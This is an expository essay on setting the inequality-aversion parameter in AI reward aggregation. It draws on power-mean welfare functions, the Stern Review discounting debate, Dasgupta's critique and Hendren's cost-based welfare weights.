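# Measured or ethically chosen inequality aversion in AI objectives

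## What the inequality-aversion parameter does and two ways to set it

An AI system that serves many people has to balance a larger total benefit against a more equal distribution. In a widely used family of rules, a single number called the inequality-aversion parameter sets that balance. At zero, only the total counts, and higher values give more weight to people who have less. Economists developed the parameter to judge income distributions, and machine-learning researchers now include it in AI objectives. They can estimate its value from what people do or say, or argue for a value on moral grounds.

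### From many rewards to one score

Developers commonly finish a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces answers, each answer gets a reward (a numerical score of how good the outcome is for a person or group), and training adjusts the model to increase its rewards. One reward would be enough if everyone agreed on what a good answer looks like. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) addresses the case where groups disagree, using countries as the groups in one dataset and demographic groups in another. At each training step, a server sends the model's answers to every group, and each group returns a reward between 0 and 1 based on how well the answers match its opinions. The server must combine these rewards into one number before it can update the model. *APPA* reports that taking the average leaves the worst-served groups behind, while taking the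 minimum helps those groups but serves everyone else somewhat less well.

A social welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's levels of benefit into one score for ranking outcomes. Any system trained for several groups at once contains such a rule, even if nobody wrote it down. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates two jobs that standard training treats as one: learning what each party wants, a statistical problem, and deciding how to combine those wants, a normative choice. A developer who pools all the feedback and fits one reward model leaves the second job to the fitting procedure. In the paper's smallest example, half of a population gives three options rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. The pooled comparisons cancel out, so the fitted model cannot identify the middle option as a compromise and may select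 one of the extremes, which leaves half the population with nothing. Summing the two groups' rewards ties all three options at 1, but any rule with even slight inequality aversion picks the middle one.

The family of rules in question is the power mean, an average with an adjustable exponent p. For N groups with rewards x₁ to x_N, the score is

W = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the score is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes by the product of the rewards, and as p falls without limit it approaches the smallest reward. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, justify this family of rules by noting that it is the only one that meets a short set of axioms. These include that a gain to anyone must not lower the score, that it must not matter who receives which reward, and that a change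 in the units of benefit must not change the ranking. The axioms determine the form of the rule but not the value of p.

Economists usually express the same choice through ε = 1 − p, so that a higher number means more concern for those who have less. Network engineers use α-fairness to share out bandwidth. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) writes α-fairness as a power mean with exponent 1 − α, which makes α the same number as ε. At ε = 0 the rule is utilitarian and counts only the total. At ε = 1 it is Nash welfare, the product. As ε rises without limit, it approaches the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, under which only the worst-off group counts. Philosophers call rules that give extra weight to the worse-off prioritarian. *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, by Adler, Anthoff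 and colleagues, compares such a rule with the simple summing of well-being that dominates climate economics.

Suppose a system serves two groups and its developer can deploy one of two policies. Policy A gives the groups rewards of 1 and 9, and policy B gives them 4 and 5. A has the higher sum (10 against 9), but B has the higher product (20 against 9). The power mean gives the following scores.

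| ε | Policy A (1, 9) | Policy B (4, 5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | A |
| about 0.26 | 4.49 | 4.49 | tie |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.49 | B |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.47 | B |
| 2 | 1.80 | 4.44 | B |
| without limit | 1.00 | 4.00 | B |

As ε rises, Policy A's score falls fast, while Policy B's hardly moves until ε gets very large because its two rewards are nearly equal. The reason can be seen in the welfare weights, which are the social value given to one extra unit of benefit for a particular group. Under this family, a group's weight is proportional to x^(−ε), where x is what the group already has. An extra unit for the group at 1 therefore counts 9^ε times as much as one for the group at 9. That means it counts the same at ε = 0, three times as much at ε = 0.5, nine times at ε = 1, and 81 times at ε = 2.

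Policy A's score of 3 at ε = 1 also means that two groups with 3 each would be exactly as good as one with 1 and one with 9. Under this rule, a fall in the total from 10 to 6 would be acceptable in return for equality. The economist Anthony Atkinson built his measure of inequality on this idea. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* describes the measure as how much society would be willing to give up to eliminate inequality.

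The tipping point of 0.26 applies only to this pair of policies. For the pair that Pardeshi and colleagues use, with rewards of (3, 0) and (1, 1), the choice flips at about 0.37. That figure assumes that a reward of zero has a definite meaning, which is not obvious for a machine's rewards. A real system has many possible policies and therefore many tipping points. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), who train policies on the rewards of several stakeholders at once, warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that a small change in p can sometimes produce a dramatically different policy. A developer may therefore need to know ε precisely in some ranges and hardly at all in others, and can't tell which without examining the available policies.

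### Unequal well-being and unequal incomes

Much of the economic evidence concerns money, so a second parameter is needed. An extra pound may do more good in a poor person's hands than in a rich person's for two separate reasons. First, the poor person may get more out of it. The individual curvature, γ, measures how fast a person's own benefit from extra money falls as that person gets richer. Second, society may give more weight to a benefit when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. The strength of this second effect is ε.

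What a study of incomes tends to pick up is the two together. Call this the income elasticity, η, the percentage by which the social value of an extra pound falls when its recipient is 1 percent richer. The link between the three takes a few lines. Let a person with income c have a benefit u proportional to c^(1−γ), with γ below 1 so that benefit is positive and rises with income. Then:

- one more pound adds to that person's benefit an amount proportional to c^(−γ);
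- the welfare weight on the added benefit is u^(−ε), which is proportional to c^(−ε(1−γ));
- the social value of the pound is the product of the two, proportional to c^(−(γ + ε(1−γ))).

So η = γ + ε(1 − γ).

If η = 0.8, a pound is worth about three times as much to society when it goes to someone with a quarter of the income. This could be because γ = 0.8 and ε = 0, which means money loses its usefulness quickly and society just adds up the benefits. It could also be because γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.6, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. In that case, money keeps more of its usefulness, and society cares about inequality for its own sake. Both explanations rank every distribution of income in the same order, so no one could tell which was true from society's choices between distributions alone.

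For a system whose rewards measure benefit itself, though, ε is 0 under the first account, so the developer should deploy policy A. Under the second account ε is 0.6, which is well past the tipping point, so policy B is better.

Economists often assume the first account. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, observe that researchers who estimate a welfare function over incomes typically attribute its curvature to the diminishing usefulness of money and leave out inequality aversion. The underlying rule is then a plain sum of wellbeing, so η is just γ, and even a good estimate of η provides no information about ε.

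Swapping γ and ε in the formula leaves η unchanged, but the two don't necessarily matter equally. In *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, Kaplow (2003) disputed the view, which he found in the literature on income taxation, that they do. He argued that the curvature of individual benefit affects the value of redistribution simply and directly, whereas the curvature of the welfare function has a subtler effect and in some cases may not matter much. The formula includes such cases. If γ is 0.9, raising ε from 0 to 2 raises η only from 0.9 to 1.1, although the same change in ε would greatly change a choice between rewards.

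### Estimating the number or arguing for it

The descriptive approach sets an ethical parameter to the value implied by observed choices or stated opinions. Pardeshi and colleagues give a version suited to computers. They suppose that a policy maker, such as a health official in the Covid-19 pandemic, was roughly maximising some power mean without naming it, and they ask how many past decisions are needed to recover the exponent. Each decision between two options narrows the range. If an official chooses (4, 5) over (1, 9), their ε must be above 0.26. If the same official then chooses (2, 9) over (4, 5), ε must also be below about 0.81. When each person's weight in the decision is known in advance, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. Real decisions are noisier than this, and the method can allow for error but then needs more data.

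Researchers can also ask people directly instead of studying decisions. Layard and Oparina had a polling firm ask 2,068 people in the United Kingdom how much it is worth to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from various starting levels. Because the questions are about well-being rather than money, the answers bear directly on ε. Layard and Oparina call the right degree of egalitarianism "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer", but they estimate the public's view of it because political decisions need one. So a person can believe the question is entirely moral and still use the descriptive approach.

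The prescriptive approach sets the parameter by moral argument. One can argue for a value directly, or state principles and work out which values satisfy them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do the latter for an AI system tasked with preserving human power, which they define by how many different goals a person can attain. Their principles include that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the score, and that adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave it unchanged. Together with some more technical conditions, these principles restrict the welfare function to a particular form with one free parameter, which must be positive. Their parameter acts on the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. On the scale used here, with ε applied to the number itself, the requirement is that ε exceed 1.

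That is a strong demand. At ε = 3, if one person drops from two attainable goals to one, no gain to three others who also started with two could make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the demand may look extreme, but defend such results by appealing to minimal individual rights. Their principles don't determine which value above 1 to choose. They list the parameter among several that can be adjusted, and note that larger values protect the least empowered more.

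Many recent papers on AI don't go even that far towards a value. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, studied how many questions a language model should ask a user before it produces something. Answering questions takes effort, but a model that guesses will tend to guess what the majority likes. Using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, they set a penalty of 0.3 for each question and 1 for each preference the system got wrong. The best number of questions was four at low ε, nine at ε = 5 and all ten at ε = 10. In their theoretical model, however, where a question and an error carry the same penalty, the best number can rise with ε and then fall back to zero. The parameter changes what users would experience, but Park and colleagues recommend no value for it and present it as a way to match "different ethical or policy priorities".

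Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, look for the best voting rule under each finite value of p and at both extremes, and say that different welfare functions may suit different settings. Kim and colleagues give whoever deploys the system a short menu of policies to choose from. In their public-health example, three policies are enough to guarantee that, for any ε the staff have in mind, one of them achieves at least 60 percent of the best attainable score. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a model that writes consensus statements for people who disagree, and includes an explicit degree of inequality aversion in its objective. The main results use ε = 0 "for ease of interpretation", and an appendix covers the product and the Rawlsian rule.

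*Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) presents the open parameter as a benefit because the user can vary it, inspect the solutions and keep the one that looks best. This is reasonable, but the user still needs a reason to choose one setting over the others. Since the Stern Review of climate policy in 2006, economists have openly disagreed about what kind of reason is acceptable.

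## The dispute over discounting after the Stern Review

The British government published the Stern Review on 30 October 2006. The economist Nicholas Stern and his team estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much harm as losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, and they called for spending about 1 percent of output a year to limit it. Earlier economic models had mostly recommended modest cuts in emissions at first and steeper cuts later. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, traces this disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate, the rate at which benefits count for less the later they come. The discount rate depends partly on η, the income elasticity introduced above, so economists who argued about the rate were also arguing about inequality and how to choose a value for η.

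### The Ramsey rule

A discount rate is the percentage by which the social value of an extra pound falls for each year that passes before someone receives it. Economists usually work it out with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

discount rate = δ + ηg

The first term, δ, discounts future well-being only because it comes later, so it applies even if future people are as rich as people today. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting Climate Change*, points out that with a δ of 2 percent, the well-being of the next generation, 35 years from now, counts half as much as our own.

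The second term is η multiplied by g, the yearly growth in consumption per person. If consumption grows by 1.3 percent a year and η = 1, an extra pound loses 1.3 percent of its value each year because the person who gets it is richer.

The rule follows from a model that Stern and his main critics shared, in which everyone alive in a given year consumes the same amount c. An extra pound in year t has a social value proportional to e^(−δt) × c^(−η). The first factor shrinks at the rate δ and, since c grows at the rate g, the second shrinks at the rate ηg, so the product shrinks at the rate δ + ηg. A small project that takes money from the present and returns it later increases social value only if it earns more than this rate.

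Raising either δ or η favours the present while consumption grows, but the two have opposite effects when consumption falls. Dasgupta considers a case where δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinks by 1 percent a year. The discount rate is then −2 percent, so a pound for the poorer people of the future counts for more than a pound now. Raising η would increase their weight further, while raising δ would reduce it however poor they were.

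The labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" were in use ten years before the Review. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace the dispute to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow, William Cline and four other economists wrote for a 1996 report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The prescriptive approach bases the discount rate on moral reasoning, while the descriptive approach bases it on evidence such as market interest rates. The economists did not settle the matter. As Greaves notes, they warned that overriding market prices on ethical grounds "opens the door to irreconcilable inconsistencies", yet in their summary for policymakers they called the choice of rate "also a question of values". Arrow later wrote that his discussions with the other lead authors had clarified his thinking, "if only by way of disagreement".

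### Stern's parameters and Nordhaus's reply

Stern set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, the discount rate is 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent.

Stern chose a low δ because he wanted to treat generations impartially. Ramsey had called discounting future well-being "ethically indefensible", and many economists and philosophers agree. Heal (2008), in *Climate Economics*, compares weighting people by when they live to giving people in Asia a different weight from people in Africa. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is a little under 10 percent.

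Setting η at 1 means that a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same whoever receives it. An extra pound is therefore worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

Small differences in the discount rate have very large effects over a century. With continuous discounting, 1 million dollars of damage in 100 years has a value today of 1 million × e^(−rate × 100). This is about 247,000 dollars at Stern's 1.4 percent, and about 4,100 dollars at 5.5 percent, which is within the 4 to 6 percent range that Greaves reports for other work on climate change. If preventing the damage costs 100,000 dollars today, the benefit is about 2.5 times the cost at the first rate and about 4 percent of the cost at the second.

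William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, had built one of the best-known models of climate and the economy. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he agreed with Stern that carbon emissions needed a price but rejected the review's discounting. His model used η = 1 and a δ that started at 3 percent and fell to about 1 percent over 300 years. He had chosen this δ so that the model would match market interest rates and actual saving rates.

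He reasoned that, in the long-run equilibrium of Ramsey's model, the discount rate equals the return on capital. Researchers can observe both that return and the growth of consumption, so choosing one of the two ethical parameters determines the other. In his example, capital returns 5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent. If η is 1, δ must be 3 percent, and if δ is 0, η must be 2.5. Stern's values would imply a return of only 2.1 percent.

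Even someone who cares only about future people has reason to care about this mismatch. If other investments return 5 percent, putting money into a climate project that returns 2 percent leaves future people with less than they could have had. Nordhaus therefore favoured investing first in machinery, education and research, including research on low-carbon technology, and tightening emissions limits as the world grew richer.

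Nordhaus ran his model three times to test how much the calibration mattered. With his usual parameters, the optimal carbon price in 2005 was about 17 dollars a ton. It rose to 159 dollars when he cut δ to 0.1 percent and kept η at 1, then fell back to about 20 dollars when he kept the lower δ but raised η to 2.25 so that the model again matched the economic data. A near-zero δ was thus compatible with his gradual policy if η was high enough. The abstract of the 2006 version blamed Stern's conclusions on the discounting of future welfare alone. The abstract of *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2007) blamed them on that discounting "combined with a specific utility function", which extends the criticism to η.

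The 2006 version also contains a thought experiment in which scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce world output by 0.01 percent forever, starting in 2200. Nordhaus calculated that a one-time payment today of 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about 7 trillion dollars, to remove the wrinkle would pass Stern's test. He called this "completely absurd".

The result comes from adding up losses over a very long future. At a δ of 0.1 percent, all future years together weigh as much as 1,000 present ones, and the years after 2200 account for about 820 of these. Growth doesn't reduce the loss's weight, because at η = 1 a loss of 0.01 percent counts the same for rich and poor. Multiplying 820 by 0.01 percent gives about 8 percent of a year's consumption. This simple calculation assumes a constant population and gives only about half of Nordhaus's figure, but even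 8 percent is a lot to give up to prevent such a small loss. At a δ of 3 percent, the same calculation gives about 0.001 percent.

A defender of Stern could reply that a loss to everyone who lives after 2200 isn't small, and that the example seems strange because it assumes we know about the loss in advance. Nordhaus also considered the case where the loss is uncertain. With only a 10 percent chance of it, Stern's discounting would still justify paying almost 2 percent of current income as insurance, and any small revision of the probability would change that premium by a large amount.

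Nordhaus also argued that asking people today to give up consumption for much richer people in the future "hardly seems ethically compelling". Under the Review's projections, consumption per person would rise from 7,600 dollars to about 94,000 dollars by 2200, or to about 81,000 dollars even with severe climate damage. This part of his case rests on a moral intuition about inequality rather than on market evidence.

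Nordhaus's objection to Stern's method was partly about authority. In the 2007 article, as Greaves quotes it, he complained that the Review takes "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner" and applies the parameters that Stern and his colleagues find persuasive. The economist Martin Weitzman similarly accused Stern of paternalism for ignoring the preferences that people show when they save and invest. But he was less sure than Nordhaus about the alternative. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), he doubted Stern's low rate but argued that economists know much less than they suppose about which interest rate to use for climate damage.

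Market returns are a doubtful guide to the discount rate. Heal notes that the return on capital equals the discount rate only if markets have no failures, people have perfect foresight and no taxes drive rates of return apart. Climate change is itself an enormous market failure. Dasgupta adds that investments in energy-intensive activities may do society more harm than good and still earn a profit, because their owners don't pay for the damage. The profit would then be a poor measure of what society gains by waiting. Later work has complicated the opposition between descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Kelleher, in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, separates five positions behind the two labels, and Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, find that methods based on markets and methods based on ethics are both open to criticism.

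### Dasgupta's objection to η = 1

Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, thought on ethical grounds that Stern had the right δ but the wrong η. Soon after the Review appeared, he wrote in *Accounting for well-being* that he had "little problem" with a δ of 0.1 percent but found η = 1 "deeply unsatisfactory". He thought this value gave too little weight to inequality, because it required large sacrifices for later generations even if they would be much better off.

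Dasgupta asked how much people should save in a simple economy with no uncertainty, where capital returns 4 percent a year and all growth comes from investment. On the best plan, the discount rate equals the return on capital, so 4 = δ + ηg. With Stern's parameters, consumption and wealth should then grow by 3.9 percent a year. Wealth yields an income of 4 percent, so to make it grow by 3.9 percent people must reinvest 3.9/4 of that income, or 97.5 percent. The actual saving rate in the United Kingdom was about 15 percent. Dasgupta concluded that the present generation would have to impoverish itself for the benefit of richer successors.

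A higher η reduces the required saving, since growth on the best plan is (4 − δ)/η. In his 2008 paper, Dasgupta puts that saving at about 49 percent of income for η = 2, 32 percent for η = 3 and 24 percent for η = 4. He suggests an η between 2 and 3, or perhaps higher.

Stern objected that the 97.5 percent figure came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed, but replied that nobody can see which parameter is responsible for what in a large computer simulation, so an ethical assumption has to be tried out somewhere simple. That is a reasonable point, but the choice of model affects the number. Greaves notes that the best rate of saving is lower if the model assumes more technical progress, because people in the future then become richer whether or not the present generation saves for them. The figure therefore shows that η = 1 does little to limit sacrifices by the poor for the rich,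 but it does not predict how much saving Stern's parameters would require in the real world.

Others who argued on ethical grounds drew a different lesson from similar results. Arrow calculated that, under assumptions he thought plausible, δ = 0 would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. He took this as a reason for a positive δ. As Greaves describes his view, morality allows people to give their own generation some priority, much as it allows parents to favour their children. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, also criticised Stern for ignoring such moral theories, which would support discounting future well-being. Dasgupta objected that raising δ would protect the present from excessive saving by counting people for less merely because of when they live. He thought it better to protect the present because it is poorer,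 which raising η does.

The table below applies the Review's growth figure of 1.3 percent to the parameters that different economists used or suggested. Cline's 1992 study reached conclusions much like Stern's. The values for Nordhaus are those that Dasgupta takes from Nordhaus's 1994 work.

| | δ | η | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $247,000 |
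| Cline | 0% | 1.5 | 1.95% | $142,000 |
| Dasgupta, lower suggestion | 0% | 2 | 2.6% | $74,000 |
| Dasgupta, higher suggestion | 0% | 3 | 3.9% | $20,000 |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $14,000 |

Dasgupta's higher suggestion gives a discount rate much closer to Nordhaus's than to Stern's, though he reached it by asking what one generation owes another. He and Stern were the two economists who argued most explicitly from ethics about the proper size of δ. So we can't predict an economist's discount rate just from knowing that they take the prescriptive approach.

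Stern's method was only partly prescriptive. According to Dasgupta, both Cline and Stern took δ from moral philosophers but η from estimates of consumer behaviour, which he called "an odd move". He credited Nordhaus with at least being consistent. He also admitted some unease about his own side, writing that there is "a fine dividing line between ethical thinking and authoritarian impulses". He thought the views of readers unpersuaded by his case for a near-zero δ should count equally, and that economists should also report results for other values.

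### The three jobs of η

Everyone in this dispute used a single η to set the weight of richer future generations against the present, the weight of rich people against poor people alive at the same time, and the aversion to risk. The standard model forces this because it applies one curve to each person's consumption. The bend in that curve makes an extra pound worth less to anyone who has more, whether that person lives in the future, is alive now, or is the same person after a lucky outcome.

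A higher η can pull climate policy in opposite directions because it gives less weight to an extra pound for richer people in the future and more weight to one for poor people today. Let an extra pound count as 1 for a person with 10,000 pounds a year. If consumption grows by 1.3 percent a year, the average person a century from now will have about 36,700 pounds, and an extra pound for that person counts as 0.27 at η = 1, 0.07 at η = 2 and 0.02 at η = 3. For someone alive today who has 2,500 pounds, the values are 4, 16 and 64.

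But some victims of climate damage a century from now may be much poorer than the average person. If they have only 5,000 pounds, an extra pound for them counts as 2 at η = 1 and 8 at η = 3, so a higher η becomes a reason to spend more on protecting the future. Risk can have the same effect. If there is an even chance that people will have 36,700 pounds or 5,000 pounds, the expected value of an extra pound for them rises from about 1.1 at η = 1 to about 4 at η = 3. Almost all of that 4 comes from the bad outcome.

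For this reason Dasgupta did not claim that his higher η would justify spending less on climate change. It could justify spending either more or less than Stern's 1 percent of output, depending on whether the danger of very bad outcomes outweighs the expected growth in consumption. He criticised the Review for not reporting how its results changed with η. The table above leaves all of this out because it assumes steady growth and identical people.

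An η that looks reasonable for one purpose can look extreme for another. Dasgupta compares two people who live on 360 dollars and 36,000 dollars a year. At η = 2, a 1 percent loss to the poorer person is as bad as a 50 percent loss to the richer one. At η = 3, it is as bad as a 93 percent loss. He thought some people, but perhaps not many, would accept even the first of these trade-offs. He relied on the saving example instead, because people's reactions to transfers also reflect worries about incentives.

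Foreign aid creates a similar difficulty. Thomas Schelling, an economist who favoured a gradual climate policy, observed that rich countries profess great concern for the victims of future climate change while giving very little to poor people now. Dasgupta puts average consumption in the rich world at about 20 times that of the poor world. At η = 3, an extra pound would then be worth 8,000 times as much in the poor world, and no rich country's aid budget reflects a ratio anywhere near that. Dasgupta replied that rich countries are responsible for much of the climate damage, but not for all the causes of present poverty, and that they can do little about bad government elsewhere. This is a sensible defence of treating the two cases differently, but it implies that the judgement depends on more than concern for inequality, so a single η can't represent it fully.

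Some economists have asked for models with separate parameters for aversion to risk, to inequality between people, and to inequality over time. Greaves reports that Beckerman and Hepburn see nothing incoherent in caring little about risk and a great deal about inequality between people. Researchers have used surveys to test whether ordinary people hold different values for the three.

### What carries over to an AI objective

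A developer who must choose between policy A, with rewards of 1 and 9, and policy B, with rewards of 4 and 5, faces only one of η's three problems, inequality between people at the same time. Dasgupta tested η = 1 by working out what it would require in a simple case and asking whether anyone could accept that, rather than whether the value sounded fair. A developer can test ε the same way, for example by asking whether equality is worth reducing policy A's total from 10 to 6, which ε = 1 would accept.

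In such a choice, both groups receive their rewards in the same period, so there is no later well-being to discount and the dispute over δ does not arise. The nearest equivalent would be to give one group a lower weight only because of which group it is, which is close to Heal's comparison with Asia and Africa. The axioms behind the power mean exclude this. Much of the argument between Stern and Nordhaus, including the part that attracted the most attention, is therefore irrelevant to ε.

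A developer cannot adopt the values of η directly either, because the dispute over discounting does not determine which reading of η is right. If η reflects only the diminishing usefulness of money, as economists often assume, then Stern's and Nordhaus's values both imply an ε of 0, and a developer who followed either of them would deploy policy A. Dasgupta allowed for other readings, in which η also reflects a preference for equality in well-being itself. On such a reading, if individual curvature γ is 0.5, the formula η = γ + ε(1 − γ) converts his suggested η values of 2 and 3 into ε values of 3 and 5, and the developer would choose policy B.

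Nordhaus could appeal to the return on capital because people trade present consumption for future consumption at a market price. Even so, this return gave him only one equation for two unknowns, so he had to fix δ before he could infer η. Nobody trades one user group's reward for another's, so no market return can show how much inequality in reward people will tolerate. Anyone estimating ε for an AI system has to start from other evidence, such as taxes, past policy decisions or survey answers.

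## The case for calibrating to observed choices

A developer who sets ε by moral argument decides how much one group of users must give up so that another can gain, usually without having been elected to make that decision. Economists who calibrate ethical parameters to observed choices worry about this kind of power. They argue that experts have no better number than the one those choices imply, or no right to impose one. Few of them claim that existing markets or tax laws are just.

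### Reasons to defer to existing choices

Weitzman thought economists should be able to distinguish their own preference for apples over oranges from other people's. He admitted that society's discount rate was difficult to infer, but thought a "good-faith effort" to infer it would have helped convince the public that Stern's team was not mainly imposing its own values (quoted by Kelleher). *Prescriptivism, Risk Aversion, and Intertemporal Substitution in Climate Economics* (Kelleher and Wagner, 2018) quotes a harsher criticism from Nordhaus, who called Stern's approach "Government House utilitarianism" and compared it to colonial rule.

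Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, collects the usual reasons for deferring to people's actual preferences. One is that nobody has a general way to show that their own preferences are superior. Another is democratic, and for this he quotes the economist Abba Lerner, who linked democracy with "letting each member of society decide what is good for himself". But Lerner's principle covers what people want for themselves, and ε concerns what some people must give up for others, so the democratic argument applies better to public decisions than to shopping or saving. Legislatures have argued about taxes and benefits for generations and reached a compromise that most people live under, even if few consider it ideal. By adopting the trade-off in that compromise, a developer at least avoids introducing a personal one.

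Using one value everywhere also prevents policies from working against each other. Suppose a health department counts a pound for the poor as worth three pounds for the rich, while a transport department counts them equally. The health department approves a scheme that gives the poor 1 million pounds and costs the rich 2.5 million. The transport department approves one that gives the rich 1.5 million and costs the poor 1 million. Together, the schemes leave the poor where they started and the rich 1 million pounds worse off. The two schemes could not both have passed under a single weight, because the health scheme passes only if the weight on the poor is above 2.5 and the transport scheme only if it is below 1.5. This is a good reason to share a value, but it doesn't determine which one, and it favours calibration only where existing policies already roughly agree.

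Finally, other people can check an estimate by obtaining the same data, changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. A United States government working group used this kind of defence in 2010 when it estimated the damage from a ton of carbon emissions. As Kelleher reports, it relied mainly on the descriptive approach to discounting, which it considered the most "defensible and transparent".

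Moral argument also has trouble producing precise numbers. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers can argue for special values, such as a δ of zero, but have no argument for an η of exactly 2. The same seems true of ε. Some familiar arguments support counting only the total, others support counting only the worst-off, and Heitzig and Potham's principles require an ε above 1, but none of these helps a developer choose between 1.5 and 3. Calibration still requires judgement too. Mintz-Woo thinks it highly unlikely that any society's preferences fit a single constant η, so somebody has to decide how to approximate them.

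### A forecast, a cost and a claim to authority

Suppose a researcher uses the method of Pardeshi and colleagues to study a health service's past decisions and estimates that ε = 0.5. A developer could cite this estimate to support three different claims.

The developer might be forecasting that officials will keep choosing this way, which would help predict whether they will object to a new system. A forecast needs a stable pattern in past decisions and some reason to expect it to continue, but the decisions don't have to be fair. If lobbying produced them and the lobbyists are still at work, the forecast may be very accurate.

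The developer might instead be describing how much is lost when benefits are moved from one group to another. If society can already move them at a known rate, a new system should not do so at a worse rate. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives or values, but it holds only if the other means exist, reach the same people and will be used.

The developer might instead be claiming that the number has moral authority because the public chose it. That claim holds only if the decisions express a view about how to weigh people against each other, the public had a fair say in them, the view carries over to the new system, and there is a moral reason to defer to it.

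One of these claims can be true when another is false. A legislature might cut the top tax rate because it expects rich people to leave the country otherwise. A researcher could use the cut to forecast later tax laws, and the threat of departure is part of the real cost of taxing the rich. But the legislators may have disliked the resulting distribution, so the cut is poor evidence of what they thought fair.

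### Hendren's argument from cost

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, develops the claim about cost in a way that requires very little agreement on ethics. He starts from a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 and 1940. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If compensation were free, this would amount to adding up everyone's gains and losses in money with equal weights. But governments compensate people through taxes and benefits, and people respond by changing how much they earn.

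Hendren therefore weights each person's gain by what it costs the government to deliver one dollar of benefit at that person's income. Using American tax returns from 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes, he estimates that this costs about 1.15 dollars for people at the bottom. When tax credits for low earners increase, some of them adjust their earnings to collect more credit, which raises the cost. At the top, a dollar of benefit from a tax cut costs only about 0.65 dollars, because high earners then report more income and pay tax on it.

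If the government takes 1 dollar of benefit from the poor, it saves 1.15 dollars, which pays for 1.15/0.65 = 1.77 dollars of benefit for the rich. Taking 1 dollar of benefit from the rich provides only about 57 cents for the poor. Hendren concludes that society should weight gains to the poor roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich, depending on the assumptions about behaviour.

The following cases show why people with different ethical views could accept this ratio.

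- A project gives the poor 1 dollar and costs the rich 2. A tax change could give the poor the same dollar at a cost to the rich of only 1.77, so even a strong egalitarian should prefer the tax change.
- A project gives the rich 1.60 dollars and costs the poor 1. Someone who cares only about the total might like it, but a tax change that cost the poor the same dollar would give the rich 1.77.
- A project gives the rich 2 dollars and costs the poor 1. The government can tax the rich by 1.77 to restore the poor person's dollar, which leaves the rich 23 cents ahead and nobody worse off.

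Each case relies only on the principle that a change is good if it benefits some people and harms nobody. Even an egalitarian who values a poor person's dollar ten times as highly as a rich person's can use the ratio of 1.77 for this purpose, because the ratio measures what the tax system can do, regardless of how much a dollar matters morally.

Economists can also interpret these weights as the government's values, which they infer from its taxes using the inverse-optimum method. The method assumes that the government chose its taxes to maximise social welfare, so that the last dollar of public money does equal good wherever it goes. Because it costs 1.77 times as much to benefit the poor as the rich, the government must then value the poor person's benefit 1.77 times as highly. Anyone who treats 1.77 as America's considered view of fairness has to assume that Congress chose its taxes this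 way, but Hendren's argument about cost doesn't depend on that assumption.

Hendren's weights also make the argument from consistency more concrete. Competition authorities sometimes judge a merger only by its effect on consumers, ignoring the owners' profits. Hendren finds that no income group's weight is more than twice another's, so he concludes that ignoring profits completely can't be efficient, even if the owners are rich.

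The argument has limits, most of which Hendren acknowledges. The most important is that the compensation has to happen. If a project gives the rich 2 dollars, costs the poor 1 and leads to no change in taxes, the poor are worse off, and an egalitarian has good reason to object. The weights are also exact only for small changes, because the cost of redistribution changes as the government redistributes more. Hendren calculates that average household income in the United States rose by about 18,300 dollars between 1979 and 2012, but would have risen by only about 15,000 if the tax system had spread the gains equally. He cautions that the method is less accurate for a change this large.

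The ratio also varies by country. Hendren cites estimates for France in which a tax cut for the rich nearly pays for itself. A dollar taken from the poor could then fund a large tax cut for the rich, so a French project should weight the poor much more heavily than an American one. This difference would come from the French tax system rather than from different national views of fairness.

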